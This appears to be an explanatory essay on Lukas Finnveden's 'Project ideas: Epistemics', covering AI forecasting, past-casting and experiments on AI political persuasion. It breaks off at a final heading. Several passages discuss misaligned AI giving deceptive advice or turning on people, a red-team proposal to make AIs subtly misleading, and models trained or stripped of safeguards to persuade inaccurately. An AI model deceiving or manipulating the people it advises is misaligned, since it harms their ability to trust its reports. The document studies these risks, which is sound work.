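# Lukas Finnveden's "Project ideas: Epistemics" and the case for using AI to improve society's reasoning

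## What is "Project ideas: Epistemics", and how did readers respond?

People who work on the risks of advanced AI use "epistemics" to mean the ways people and institutions form beliefs, and how reliably those ways lead to true beliefs. A country's epistemics include its newspapers' corrections policies and people's habit of forwarding alarming messages without checking them. "AI for epistemics" is work that uses or shapes AI to help people form more accurate and better considered beliefs. Lukas Finnveden's *Project ideas: Epistemics* (2024) lists such work, including experiments to run, organisations to found and laws to draft. Finnveden's premise is that AI could soon play a huge role in how people form beliefs, and that there is still a chance to influence whether that role is good or bad.

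Finnveden worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and then at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, according to the biography at Forethought, a research group that hosts the post. Finnveden's forum profile lists a newer job as a research analyst at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Finnveden had already written on the subject, co-writing *Truthful AI*, on developing and governing AI that does not lie, in 2021, and *AGI and Lock-in*, with Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in 2022.

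The post belongs to a series of five, made up of an introduction and four lists of projects. According to the introduction, Forethought's *Project Ideas for Making Transformative AI Go Well* (2024), the projects would all be especially valuable if transformative AI arrives within about ten years, and they are not mainly about controlling AI or aligning it with human intentions. Transformative AI means AI that can automate almost all economically relevant work, with similarly large effects on society. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intended. The fear is that failed alignment could lead to AI takeover, in which systems with unintended goals seize power from humans.

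Finnveden still takes the risk of misaligned AI seriously, and one of the main aims of the epistemics list is to help people judge whether a system is dangerous. But most of the projects in the series would be worth doing even if AI were certain to be aligned, and some would matter most if it were certain to be misaligned. The other lists cover governance during explosive technological growth, the sentience and rights of digital minds, backup plans for misaligned AI, and ways for AI to improve cooperation. The last two share a post.

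Forethought dates the epistemics post to 3 January 2024 and records an update on 20 May 2025. Copies appeared on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, on 4 January and on LessWrong, a forum with a long-running interest in reasoning and AI risk, on 5 January. There is also a copy on Finnveden's Substack. In every version, Finnveden thanks Carl Shulman "for many of the ideas". In the series introduction, he says that few of the ideas in any of the posts are original to him, and that the people he credits have not necessarily read the write-up or agreed with it.

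### What is on the list

Before describing the projects, Finnveden argues for starting early because people will want good AI advice before the hardest decisions arrive, and because some of what happens now may be difficult to undo. The second reason is called "path dependence", which means that early events settle a later outcome that could have gone otherwise. One situation Finnveden wants advice for is an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast AI progress in which AI systems do the AI research.

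The projects fall under three headings. The first is differential technology development, which means speeding up helpful technologies relative to dangerous ones so that the helpful ones come first. Here the helpful ones are AI abilities that let people get correct answers to especially important questions, and Finnveden singles out forecasting, philosophy and detecting dishonest persuasion. The dangerous ones include anything that speeds up AI research.

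A good example is what forecasters call past-casting, an experiment that would be close to impossible with people because human experts can't forget the last two years. Researchers can take a language model whose training data stops at a known date and ask it for the probability of later events whose outcomes are now known. They can then score its answers against those outcomes, change the method and try again.

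Finnveden would rather people make this sort of progress by eliciting models' latent capabilities (things the models could do but do not yet do for users) than by adding new ones, which a misaligned model could use in a takeover. Elicitation also shows people what a model can do and lets them use its abilities to supervise other AI. This preference is why Finnveden is interested in scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people check AI work they could not judge unaided, for instance by having AIs debate or critique it. Finnveden concedes that better elicitation could also speed up AI research, and so suggests focusing on neglected uses like forecasting and avoiding coding, where companies already have strong commercial incentives to make progress.

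AI tools can improve society's reasoning only if people use them, and they do harm if people believe them too readily. Finnveden addresses both problems under the heading "Get AI to be used & (appropriately) trusted". Finnveden does not know whether the public will trust AI too little or too much, and proposes surveys to find out. Another idea is a company or non-profit that uses the best available AI in-house to produce thorough analyses of important topics. Finnveden's model is GiveWell, a charity evaluator that many people trust because it writes up its research in enough detail for outsiders to check parts of it. With AI doing much of the reading and modelling, an organisation might do similar research on far more subjects, from social science to technical questions that matter for policy. The same heading covers truthfulness evaluations, which test whether an AI system's statements are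 true, consistent and not misleading.

The remaining heading is legislation against bad persuasion. One suggestion is to require live AI-generated content paid for by a political campaign to include a citation for every claim. Finnveden thinks it would plausibly be good if this rule made engaging campaign chatbots hard to build.

Finnveden points out that the three headings overlap. For example, a law that kept manipulative chatbots out of politics would make it easier for people to trust the honest ones.

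Finnveden's two favourite projects are the legislation and the organisation that uses AI to investigate important questions. A few people with funding could have started the organisation that month, but Finnveden offers only a handful of ideas for the legislation and writes, "I'm not sure what such legislation should look like". Presumably it is still a favourite because of what it might prevent.

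The whole list is uneven in this way, and Finnveden is open about it. He ends the post with a reminder that "it's very incomplete", and he warns in the series introduction that most of the projects are informal notes that need more thought before anyone could begin. He tags each project with the skills it needs, such as machine learning, governance, writing or interviewing, and invites interested readers to get in touch. The post is more a list of projects for others to take up than a research agenda, so it would be unfair to fault it for leaving the designs unfinished.

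### Votes, comments and a bot contest

The post drew little response on the EA Forum. It had a score of 43 from readers' votes, and its only comment in a stored copy of the page came from SummaryBot, the forum's automated summariser.

LessWrong readers also gave it 43 points and left four comments. That was the highest score of the four lists. Finnveden's author page there shows 20 points for the digital minds list, 18 for backup plans and cooperation, and 14 for governance. The introduction got 44, and a 2025 post that Finnveden co-wrote, on how a small group could use AI to seize power, got 128. Votes on two forums with overlapping readerships are weak evidence of anything, and they can't show whether the few people able to start such an organisation read the post and were persuaded by it.

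Finnveden worried about superhuman persuasion, about people using AI assistants to shut out views they dislike, and about a world in which people no longer lose influence by being wrong. One LessWrong reader suggested adding another harm, which is that people attribute an inner humanity to AIs that merely produce its outward form. The reader said this was already happening and that modest improvements would make it much more common. This is a good addition because the harm requires neither a manipulator nor superhuman ability. But it is in some tension with Finnveden's list on digital minds, which starts from the possibility that some AI systems will soon be sentient. If they are, people could also err by seeing too little inner life in a machine.

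Another question in the thread was which epistemic tools the market will supply unaided. One commenter announced the "Motley Bot Challenge", a contest they had just set up on Manifold, a site where people bet play money called mana on future events. The contest rewards bots that use language models to forecast well on a wide mix of questions. The account behind the contest is CDBiddulph, in all likelihood the LessWrong writer Caleb Biddulph. The contest was a few days older than the LessWrong copy of Finnveden's post, so the post did not prompt it.

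According to Manifold's page for the challenge, on 1 December 2024 Biddulph would pick 1,000 random yes-or-no markets due to resolve in about a month. A bot could bet one mana on yes or no in each market, or abstain. The challenge would count as a full success if the best bot made a profit of at least 100 mana, and as a failure if it made no profit. Biddulph calculated that if every market stood at 50 percent and a bot bet on all of them, it would need 550 correct guesses to make 100 mana, which would happen by luck about 0.07 percent of the time. Traders were hopeful, at one point pricing the main market at 68 percent.

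Hardly anybody built a bot, although Biddulph published starter code in November and offered to pay about $50 per entry towards the cost of running a model. Biddulph eventually entered their own bot, which ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Excluding duplicate listings and a few markets the bot could not trade in left 913 markets. The bot lost 24 mana, and the question resolved "no" on 9 January 2025.

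Biddulph attributed the loss to the way the bot bet on questions that were nearly settled. The bot estimated a probability without seeing the market price, then bought "yes" if its estimate was higher than the price and "no" if it was lower. Many of the questions closed at the end of the year, and by December their prices were close to 0 or 100 percent. The bot's estimates were a little less extreme, so it bet against the likely outcome. In one market about professional wrestling, the price was 97 percent and the bot's estimate was 88, so it bet on "no" and lost when the answer was "yes". Its written reasoning showed that it had considered the question's whole five-month span instead of the few weeks left. The same thing happened repeatedly.

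Bets like these usually lose a little and occasionally win a lot. One lucky bet, on an earthquake in California, brought in 34 mana. Without it the bot would have lost about 58 mana, and with one more like it the bot would have made a profit. The actual loss of 24 mana on 913 one-mana bets was under 3 percent of the stake, and with such uneven payoffs it is very weak evidence of how well the model could forecast. One trader commented that a forecasting tournament would have been a fairer test, because trading against a price takes skills beyond turning a forecast into a number. Models have also improved a great deal since then. *AI forecasting in 2026*, an overview on the EA Forum, puts bots ahead of the general public but behind the best human forecasters.

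### The same idea as a startup

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, published a post with a very similar message in May 2024. In *The most interesting startup idea I've seen recently*, Benjamin Todd (2024) proposed organisations that use AI to improve forecasting and decision-making, and thanked Carl Shulman "who first suggested it". Todd had come across the idea on a visit to the San Francisco Bay Area that February. The post doesn't mention Finnveden's list. The most likely explanation is that both writers got the idea from Shulman, rather than one from the other.

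Todd's version is more of a business plan. It starts from the idea that people who want to help during rapid AI progress should build something that improves as AI does, so that their ability to help speeds up too. The organisation might begin with ordinary paying work, such as finance, and gain scale, credibility and money. Unlike the founders of a normal company, its founders would design the product for a crisis. They might give political leaders a free version, so that the leaders already use the tool for other things when a huge decision about AI regulation suddenly comes up. Finnveden had made the related point that reputation takes years to build, which favours those who start early.

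Todd also shares Finnveden's unease about making AI more capable in general, and suggests that working out when existing models are truthful is safer than developing new frontier models for forecasting. Todd's post doesn't mention laws against persuasion, and it too lacks what Todd calls a "fleshed out proposal".

The discussion under Todd's post was more practical than the one under Finnveden's. A commenter from the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a small group that builds forecasting tools, said the institute had reached a similar conclusion in 2021. The commenter also corrected Todd, who had taken the profits of one company's bot on Manifold as a sign that it beat the collective forecast of the humans there. The commenter replied that a smart human can easily do as well, and that the profits showed only that a bot could add value and outperform some people.

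The same commenter hoped more funders would look into the area, which the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker, had made a priority. Todd's plan to start with paying customers would make an organisation less dependent on grants. But Todd acknowledges that an organisation that wants money and access to the leading models may have to give up some of the independence that would make people trust it.

Finnveden returned to the subject in August 2024 with a longer essay, *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, which lists the January post among earlier work and again credits Shulman with many of its ideas. It scored slightly higher than the January post, with 48 points on LessWrong and 66 on the EA Forum, according to Finnveden's page there.

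## Why would society's reasoning matter so much if AI advances quickly?

Finnveden's case has two halves: why AI's effect on epistemics matters, and why anyone should work on it now. He never sets it out step by step, but the January 2024 post and the August essay together come to roughly five premises:

1. AI will have a very large influence on how people find out what is true and how information spreads.
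2. That influence could make people's beliefs much more accurate or much less accurate.
3. Most of the worst outcomes from advanced AI would come from people misjudging a risk, so accurate beliefs would prevent many of them.
4. AI that can help with those judgements will not necessarily arrive before AI that creates the dangers.
5. Some early developments in how people use and trust AI will be hard to reverse.

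The first three premises are about importance and the last two are about urgency. Either of the last two would be enough to show urgency, so someone who doubts that early mistakes are permanent could still want good advice in time for the first dangerous systems.

### What AI could do to people's beliefs

Finnveden gives three ways AI could help. First, people could become far more confident that AI systems are seeking the truth and reporting it honestly than they can usually be with human experts, although in some cases that would take significant progress on alignment. Second, AI would make careful investigation take much less effort. Third, society can already agree on questions where the evidence is overwhelming, and Finnveden hopes that AI could produce evidence that strong on much harder ones.

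The remaining way is to run experiments on reasoning itself. Past-casting is one example, and researchers could use the same approach to compare ways of training a model or of having several AIs argue with each other. Finnveden imagines checking a method by having it predict events in 2030 from 2020 data. Good results would also support the other two hopes, since a system that keeps getting unseen questions right is probably investigating well and reporting honestly. But a good record on questions with known answers is weaker evidence when nobody can check the answer and the system has a reason to deceive.

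On the harmful side, Finnveden expects AI to become significantly better than humans at persuasion, partly because a widely used model could learn from more conversations than any person has ever had. People's beliefs might then depend less on what is true and more on what those who control AI systems want them to believe. A personal assistant that filters information could defend against this, but someone could also ask it to protect them from views they now find reprehensible, and so never discover that one of those views was correct. Communities could also pressure their members into using such filters.

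The last harm is that people may no longer need accurate beliefs. Up to now, groups that badly misread the world have tended to lose influence. If people can hand every decision to AI, they can believe nonsense and stay powerful. Finnveden doesn't know how much this pressure has mattered in the past, and he points out that religions have made many false claims and still spread, sometimes strengthening the groups that adopted them. This harm is hard to prevent because it comes from the same easy delegation to AI that makes the investigations possible.

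### Unforced errors

In his August essay, Finnveden claims that most of the risk of AI takeover comes from "unforced errors". Hardly anyone powerful wants AI to seize power, so if it does, it will probably be because someone underestimated the danger and went ahead. Finnveden writes that his own probability of takeover "would more than halve" if people were going to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. (Things that well-calibrated people call 10 percent likely happen about one time in ten.) He thinks most of the risk of human extinction also comes from unforced errors.

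**An illustration, with invented numbers.** Suppose the risk of takeover is 10 percent. Let *e* be the share of that risk due to error, and *p* the share of those errors that good advice would prevent. Then:

new risk = 10% × (1 − *e* × *p*)

Halving the risk requires *e* × *p* to be at least 0.5. If error accounts for 80 percent of the risk, advice has to prevent 62.5 percent of the errors, and if it accounts for 60 percent, advice has to prevent about 83 percent of them. If error accounts for less than half of the risk, even preventing every error would not halve it.

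The claim also compares today's world with one in which people have well-calibrated beliefs, and any single project would close only a little of that gap. With *e* at 0.8 and *p* at 0.7, closing the whole gap lowers the risk from 10 percent to 4.4 percent. A project that achieved a hundredth of that reduction would lower the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. This is far less than halving the risk, but it might still be an excellent use of a small organisation's time.

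The main reason to doubt that *e* is so high is that people can see a risk correctly and take it anyway. Finnveden gives one version of this in a footnote to the August essay. In a race to build powerful AI, competitors might think the gap between winning and losing to a rival is about as large as the gap between losing and an AI takeover. They would then accept a real chance of takeover to improve their chance of winning. Finnveden expects such races mainly between states, because a government that saw a significant risk would stop a race between its own companies. He is fairly optimistic that states would also find a way to stop if everyone involved put the probability of takeover at, say, 20 percent or more. The illustration uses 10 percent, which is below that level, so accurate beliefs might not stop a race between states.

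Company leaders can also be tempted to gamble, since they would get much of the gain while everyone shares the loss. Better information for the leaders would not help much with this, but informing voters and regulators might. This is a reason to care about how well society reasons in general, as well as how well a few decision-makers do.

An obvious objection to asking AI whether AI is dangerous is that a misaligned system would give untrustworthy advice. Finnveden accepts in a footnote that people worried about misalignment should trust AI advice less, but he thinks such advice could still be useful in some plausible situations. Developers might have aligned systems at one level of capability and worry about the next. Or a system might behave well in general, or on questions where people can spot-check its answers, and still might suddenly turn on them.

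The reply is convincing when an older, trusted system is advising on a newer one. It is weaker when the system advising may be waiting to turn against people, because they can't spot-check its intentions. Such a system could still help with things people can examine themselves, such as the design of a treaty or a monitoring scheme.

### Why not leave it to later AI?

Finnveden argues that the ability to cause a problem may arrive before the ability to analyse it. This is his response to what he calls one of the best arguments against working on hard questions today, which is that AI will soon be much better than people at analysing them, so perhaps people should wait. Current AI methods work best with plentiful feedback, and building a dangerous technology probably gives better feedback than working out a good policy for it. An engineer soon finds out if a device doesn't work, whereas a policy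 analyst may wait years for an outcome and then not know what caused it.

The August essay develops this into a contrast between "building" and "understanding". Building usually has better feedback, is easier to capture in precise mathematics, is easier to divide into specialised parts, and is less political. Finnveden acknowledges exceptions to all four differences. He doesn't think the gap will last, because he expects sufficiently capable AI to be easy to use for forecasting and strategy, but he worries that understanding will lag behind building when transformative AI first appears.

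AI has improved quickly on tasks where answers are easy to check. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI. Between June 2024 and December 2025, the accuracy of leading models rose from 1 percent to 41 percent on a test of research-level mathematics, and from 32 percent to 65 percent on a test of real software problems. Policy advice is harder to test this way because people may not agree on the right answer, even in hindsight.

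A LessWrong commenter responded pessimistically in 2026 to Forethought's article *AI for epistemics: the good, the bad and the ugly*, which had argued that AI could improve people's understanding because it will think more cheaply than humans and draw on more knowledge than any of them has. The commenter replied that AI already does both, but that this has helped surprisingly little outside areas like maths and coding. For example, they couldn't trust an AI to tell them whether the conclusions of a paper from an unfamiliar field were reasonable. They expected companies to keep extending training to whatever a computer can mark automatically, while philosophy and long-term strategy fell behind. Forethought also interviewed Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and AI safety, about whether AI's wisdom will inevitably lag dangerously behind its raw abilities.

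One reader replied to the commenter that language models' general reasoning is improving, and that they lack metacognition, the ability to monitor and correct their own thinking, which developers have several ways to supply. The commenter's remaining hope was that the current approach would fail outside maths and coding, forcing researchers to find one that reasons better everywhere. Another reader of Forethought's article thought checking was more of a bottleneck than insight, because nearly everything people believe about the wider world reaches them through a long chain of other people. AI could do a huge amount of the clerical work of tracing claims back to their evidence. This seems to me the most practical of the answers, since a citation can be traced correctly even when the question it bears on has no right answer.

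Even if the commenter is right about the gap, a lack of feedback may not be the cause. Companies have put enormous effort into mathematics and coding, and may have neglected judgement. If so, a modest amount of work on judgement could achieve a lot, which would make the projects on Finnveden's list more promising. The gap will be harder to close if it comes from a lack of feedback.

Leaving the whole job to automated researchers is also risky. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* describes how methods good enough to improve themselves might optimise for the wrong thing without anyone being able to detect it.

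### How persuasive is AI already?

The same LessWrong commenter listed manipulating people among the skills for which feedback is fast and easy to get. Finnveden had similarly argued in August 2024 that it is easier to measure whether you have persuaded someone than whether you have persuaded them of something true. Researchers have since run very large experiments on this.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The chats lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by 9.4 points in a typical condition. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36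 to 42 percent of the original effect.

Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared, added less than half a point. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence worked better, raising the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, but it also made the claims less accurate. With that instruction, 62 percent of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

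Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a model to predict which of several replies would shift a person's opinion most, and used it to choose what the chatbot said. In open-source models, this added 2.3 points of persuasion and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. This is a small demonstration of Finnveden's worry, because the training rewarded changing people's beliefs without rewarding accuracy. The most persuasive combination they estimated had an effect of 15.9 points, and about 30 percent of its claims were inaccurate. Yet the false claims did not seem to be what persuaded people, since one model that was told to make up information made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

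Finnveden had hoped AI would be better at persuading people of true things than false ones, and he cited an early test in which it was. The results of Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, are discouraging. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued either for it or against it. A version of GPT-4o stripped of its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. Ordinary GPT-4o was nearly as effective at promoting the theories and almost never refused. Even so, a developer might be able to require a model to be accurate without making it much less persuasive when it argues honestly.

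But when Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate arguments, the rise shrank to 4.6 points, while the fall stayed at about 11. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies. A developer can therefore make the advantage for truth large, but whoever writes the instructions can also remove it.

Finnveden predicted that AI would become more persuasive than humans, and in written conversation it has. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) matched AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money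 to Save the Children.

The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come mostly from speed. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and pace, it lost its lead over debaters who had since practised against it. Finnveden had expected the advantage to come from vast experience of conversation, but there is little sign of that in this study.

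The role of facts is also disputed. In two experiments with 19,145 participants, Chen and colleagues used the same fact-heavy instruction as the *Science* paper. It made Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok more persuasive but roughly halved GPT-5's effect, and overall it made no difference. The chatbots were also more persuasive than real campaign adverts. On whether illegal immigrants should qualify for lower in-state college tuition, a chat raised support by about 20 percentage points and an advert by 13.5. Part of the difference may be due to the time people spent on each, since the advert was a video of up to a minute and the chat lasted about seven turns.

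All of these experiments put one persuader in front of a participant who had agreed to take part. Outside a survey, people can close the chat, and rival campaigns can use the same models. Hackenburg and colleagues question how many people would choose to sit through long political arguments with a chatbot. The experiments show that AI can out-argue people in text, but not whether those who control AI could steer a whole society's beliefs. That probably depends on how many people get their information through a single assistant.

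### Could early mistakes last?

Finnveden has three arguments for path dependence. The most basic is that people need good judgement to recognise better sources of judgement. If their judgement gets bad enough, they may prefer whichever method lets them keep their current views. He thinks the danger is greatest in subjects like ethics, where people have few objective standards to check their views against.

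Another is reputation, since an institution that starts early may keep a semi-permanent advantage. But Forethought points out that an early but flawed tool could also win people's trust and then be hard to replace.

The most original argument for acting early is that, on many controversial questions, nobody yet knows which side AI-based methods will favour. People might therefore agree now that certain methods are reliable, and promise to give their conclusions significant weight. Once people know the answers, those who dislike them have a reason to deny that the methods work. I find this persuasive as a reason to hurry, but less so as a plan, because people can still back out of the agreement when they dislike the conclusions. Having agreed early would at least make backing out more embarrassing.

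Forethought's 2026 article argues more generally that good and bad epistemics both reinforce themselves. Its examples are the Scientific Revolution for good epistemics and, for bad, cults that make members cut contact with friends and family who ask questions. AI would create new feedback loops. Later models learn from text that earlier models wrote, so errors can carry over, and the behavior of early AI systems shapes what users expect and what companies can sell.

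Forethought admits there are forces in the other direction. Distorting what people believe takes work and willing accomplices, and it tends to provoke opposition. People also adapt, for instance by trusting a polluted source less. And there are limits to how good or bad epistemics can get, because some things are impossible to predict and people aren't infinitely suggestible. Forethought answers that AI can supply the labour that accomplices used to, and can change the environment faster than people adapt. It concedes in a footnote that the point about speed may apply more to epistemics getting very bad than very good.

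A little experimental evidence supports the hopeful view. Costello and colleagues told the participants whom the AI had misled what it had done, and a second chat then corrected the false claims. Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 19 points, to below its level before the first chat. But the false beliefs were only minutes old, and the participants had not chosen an assistant that would keep the correction from them.

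## Can AI be made good at forecasting and at helping people reason?

Finnveden would rather elicit AI's latent capabilities than add to them. His August 2024 essay gives the example of an AI trained to predict share prices, which might learn a great deal about how the world works while its developers see only the predicted prices.

Finnveden accepts the risk that better elicitation will also speed up AI research. This is partly because he thinks companies can probably build dangerous models by scaling up and tinkering with what they have, so better reasoning wouldn't bring those models much closer. That is doubtful, because repeated searching, self-checking and combining several attempts all help a model forecast, and presumably help it do research too. If the methods carry over, working on forecasting but not coding gives only partial protection.

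### Practising on the past

Forecasting suits this kind of work because anybody can check the results. Researchers usually mark forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and answering 50 percent to every question scores 0.25. Exaggerating makes the expected score worse. Someone who thinks an event is 80 percent likely can expect a score of 0.16 from saying so (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64), but 0.20 from claiming to be certain.

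Good forecasters' scores often differ by only 0.01 or 0.02. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a score of 0.086 for the company's own forecasters across 16 races and 0.101 for the betting site Polymarket, with one race still undecided.

Past-casting tests a model on questions about events that happened after its training data ends. Researchers first set some of the questions aside. They try different methods on the rest, such as having the model look up how often similar things have happened, and keep whatever lowers the Brier score. Then they test the best method on the questions they set aside, because the best of fifty methods may have scored well by luck.

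Keeping later information out of such a test is hard because a forecaster needs to read the news, and publishers update old articles in ways that reveal what happened next. To avoid this, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues in 2024 allowed their system to use only a few websites with reliable dates. Finnveden points out that this cut it off from most of the web.

Leaks like these are one reason people disputed early claims that AI had caught up with human forecasters. In 2024 Phan and colleagues reported that their bot had narrowly beaten the human crowd on 177 old questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, scoring 0.0934 to the crowd's 0.0952, where lower is better. But the bot's score included a statistical correction that the crowd's didn't, and without it the bot scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. Halawi then found that the result didn't hold on a different set of questions. Search results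 with the wrong dates may also have given the bot information from after the date it was supposed to be forecasting from.

Telling a model to ignore outcomes in its training data doesn't solve the problem. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* measured a 52 percent gap in Brier score between models given this instruction and models whose training data didn't include the outcomes.

Several groups have now built models that never read text from after a cutoff date, so they have no later knowledge to forget. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents twelve models, each trained from scratch on about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with cutoffs a year apart from 2013 to 2024. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) present chat models of the same kind. They describe the accuracy of such a model as a conservative lower bound, because it includes only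 the predictability that remains without leaks from later text.

How much the leaks matter seems to vary. In *DatedGPT*, models predicting share returns from news headlines gained a clear unearned advantage if they had read text from the period they were predicting. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) found only a modest advantage in a similar task, which surprised the researchers. Both results concern share prices, which a model is less likely to remember than the winner of an election, so they are weak evidence about leaks in political questions.

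These models are also small. Those in *DatedGPT* have 1.3 billion parameters, fewer than the largest GPT-2 model from 2019, and a method that helps a weak model may not help a strong one. Finnveden's more ambitious idea is to train a large model on all its text in date order. A single training run would then produce a usable model for every date along the way. The model would also constantly practice prediction, since it wouldn't have seen each new month of text before, and researchers could insert explicit forecasting questions during training.

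Nobody knows how training a large model on text in date order would affect its abilities. Developers normally shuffle their data and may want to train on it more than once, which is awkward if the model has to finish 2015 before starting on 2016. A company also has to commit to date order before an expensive training run begins, so Finnveden wants small trials early, along with work on dating old text. The dating doesn't have to be perfect, since the model only loses a little training data if an old page is labelled as new. The more serious mistake is labelling a new page as old, which can spoil the test.

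### From tomorrow's newspaper to the next decade

Past events are limited in number, so the August essay also describes how AI could create new forecasting questions to practise on. For short-range forecasting, one AI could write questions about tomorrow's newspaper, others could forecast the answers, and another could read the paper the next day and grade the forecasts. This could produce enough data for a model to learn hunches that neither it nor anyone else can put into words.

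Questions about the next one to twelve months give feedback too slowly for that. For these questions, Finnveden would instruct different systems to reason in different ways, check that they do, and teach models whichever ways work best.

Finnveden expects that questions about anything more than a year away will have no known answers to train on, so people would have to judge the reasoning themselves. Researchers would use the medium-range questions to learn what good reasoning looks like. People need to be able to understand the lessons, such as whether arguments from analogy tend to work, because a 100,000-word prompt that gets good results for unknown reasons wouldn't help them judge a forecast for 2040.

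Finnveden also proposes having a team make the AIs as subtly misleading as possible, to see whether people taking their advice notice. If they don't, he thinks we should assume that a scheming AI could mislead us about both medium-range and long-range questions. This test is one of the best parts of the plan, because a good track record doesn't rule out deception. The plan is weakest where it extrapolates from months to decades. Reasoning that works over six months may rely on most things staying the same, which is a poor assumption for a period that includes transformative AI. Models trained without data from the last 30 years would help test whether such reasoning holds over decades, if anyone could make good ones.

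### How good are the bots now?

In October 2025, AI models were still worse at forecasting than the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported results from ForecastBench, its test of AI on questions that nobody can answer yet. The best model scored 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments (lower scores are better). Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, which suggested they would match superforecasters in late 2026. The institute's later *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* estimated that this would happen in November 2026, with a 95 percent interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

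Parity with superforecasters seems to have come slightly early. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best was from Cassi AI, and others were from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets. These questions need more judgement than the other half of the test, which a computer generates from published statistics.

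Metaculus runs a separate contest, now called FutureEval, between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the bot team's score in every season. A score of zero means the teams tied, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant win for professionals? |
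|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The professionals have beaten the bots all six times, but the last two margins were tiny. According to Metaculus, the 95 percent interval for the bots' score relative to the professionals' was −28.63 to −11.41 in Q2 2025 and −4.87 to 2.37 in spring 2026. In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

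Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that superforecasters have lost their lead. It objects that ForecastBench compares the newest AI with forecasts that people made in 2024, working largely alone and with little chance to update. The institute admits that its comparison grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for fall 2026. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells human forecasts, but its criticism is fair. The criticism doesn't apply to FutureEval, where the professionals forecast at the same time as the bots. Good Judgment also cites Metaculus's professionals as leading "by a large margin", which was true in 2025 but no longer is.

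The company's other main complaint, that a model could do well on market questions by copying the market price, is harder to dismiss. ForecastBench shows its AIs the price on these questions, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and found none that demonstrably beat the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. So the market half of the test can't show that either of them adds anything to the market, and it is a weak basis for saying which is better.

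The comparison is also unfair to AI in one way. A reader of the institute's EA Forum post pointed out that it compared a single model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than any one member's forecast. Cassi's system gets some of the same benefit by combining several models.

Some sceptics have changed their minds. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he now thinks language models are close to matching the best people on social and political questions, though a year earlier he had written that they couldn't compete. He works with an AI forecasting company, but his evidence is public. On 20 August, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone.

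Together, the results put the best bots about level with the best people on questions that resolve within months and have clear answers. Finnveden most wanted help with quite different questions. He was especially interested in conditional forecasts, or forecasts of what will happen if someone takes a certain action, because governments need them to choose between policies. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs on conditional forecasts about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional forecasts.

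A correct conditional forecast can still mislead people about causes. If a party tends to win elections when the economy is already bad, its victory will predict a bad economy without causing one. Researchers can't rerun real history, so the institute is turning to *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building civilisations. There they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

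AI progress is another gap. Alexander notes that both human and AI superforecasters keep underestimating it, which is unfortunate for anybody hoping for advice about an intelligence explosion. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Problem (one of a handful of famous math problems with million-dollar prizes) by the end of the year, but AI solved one within a few months.

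### Tools for people's own reasoning

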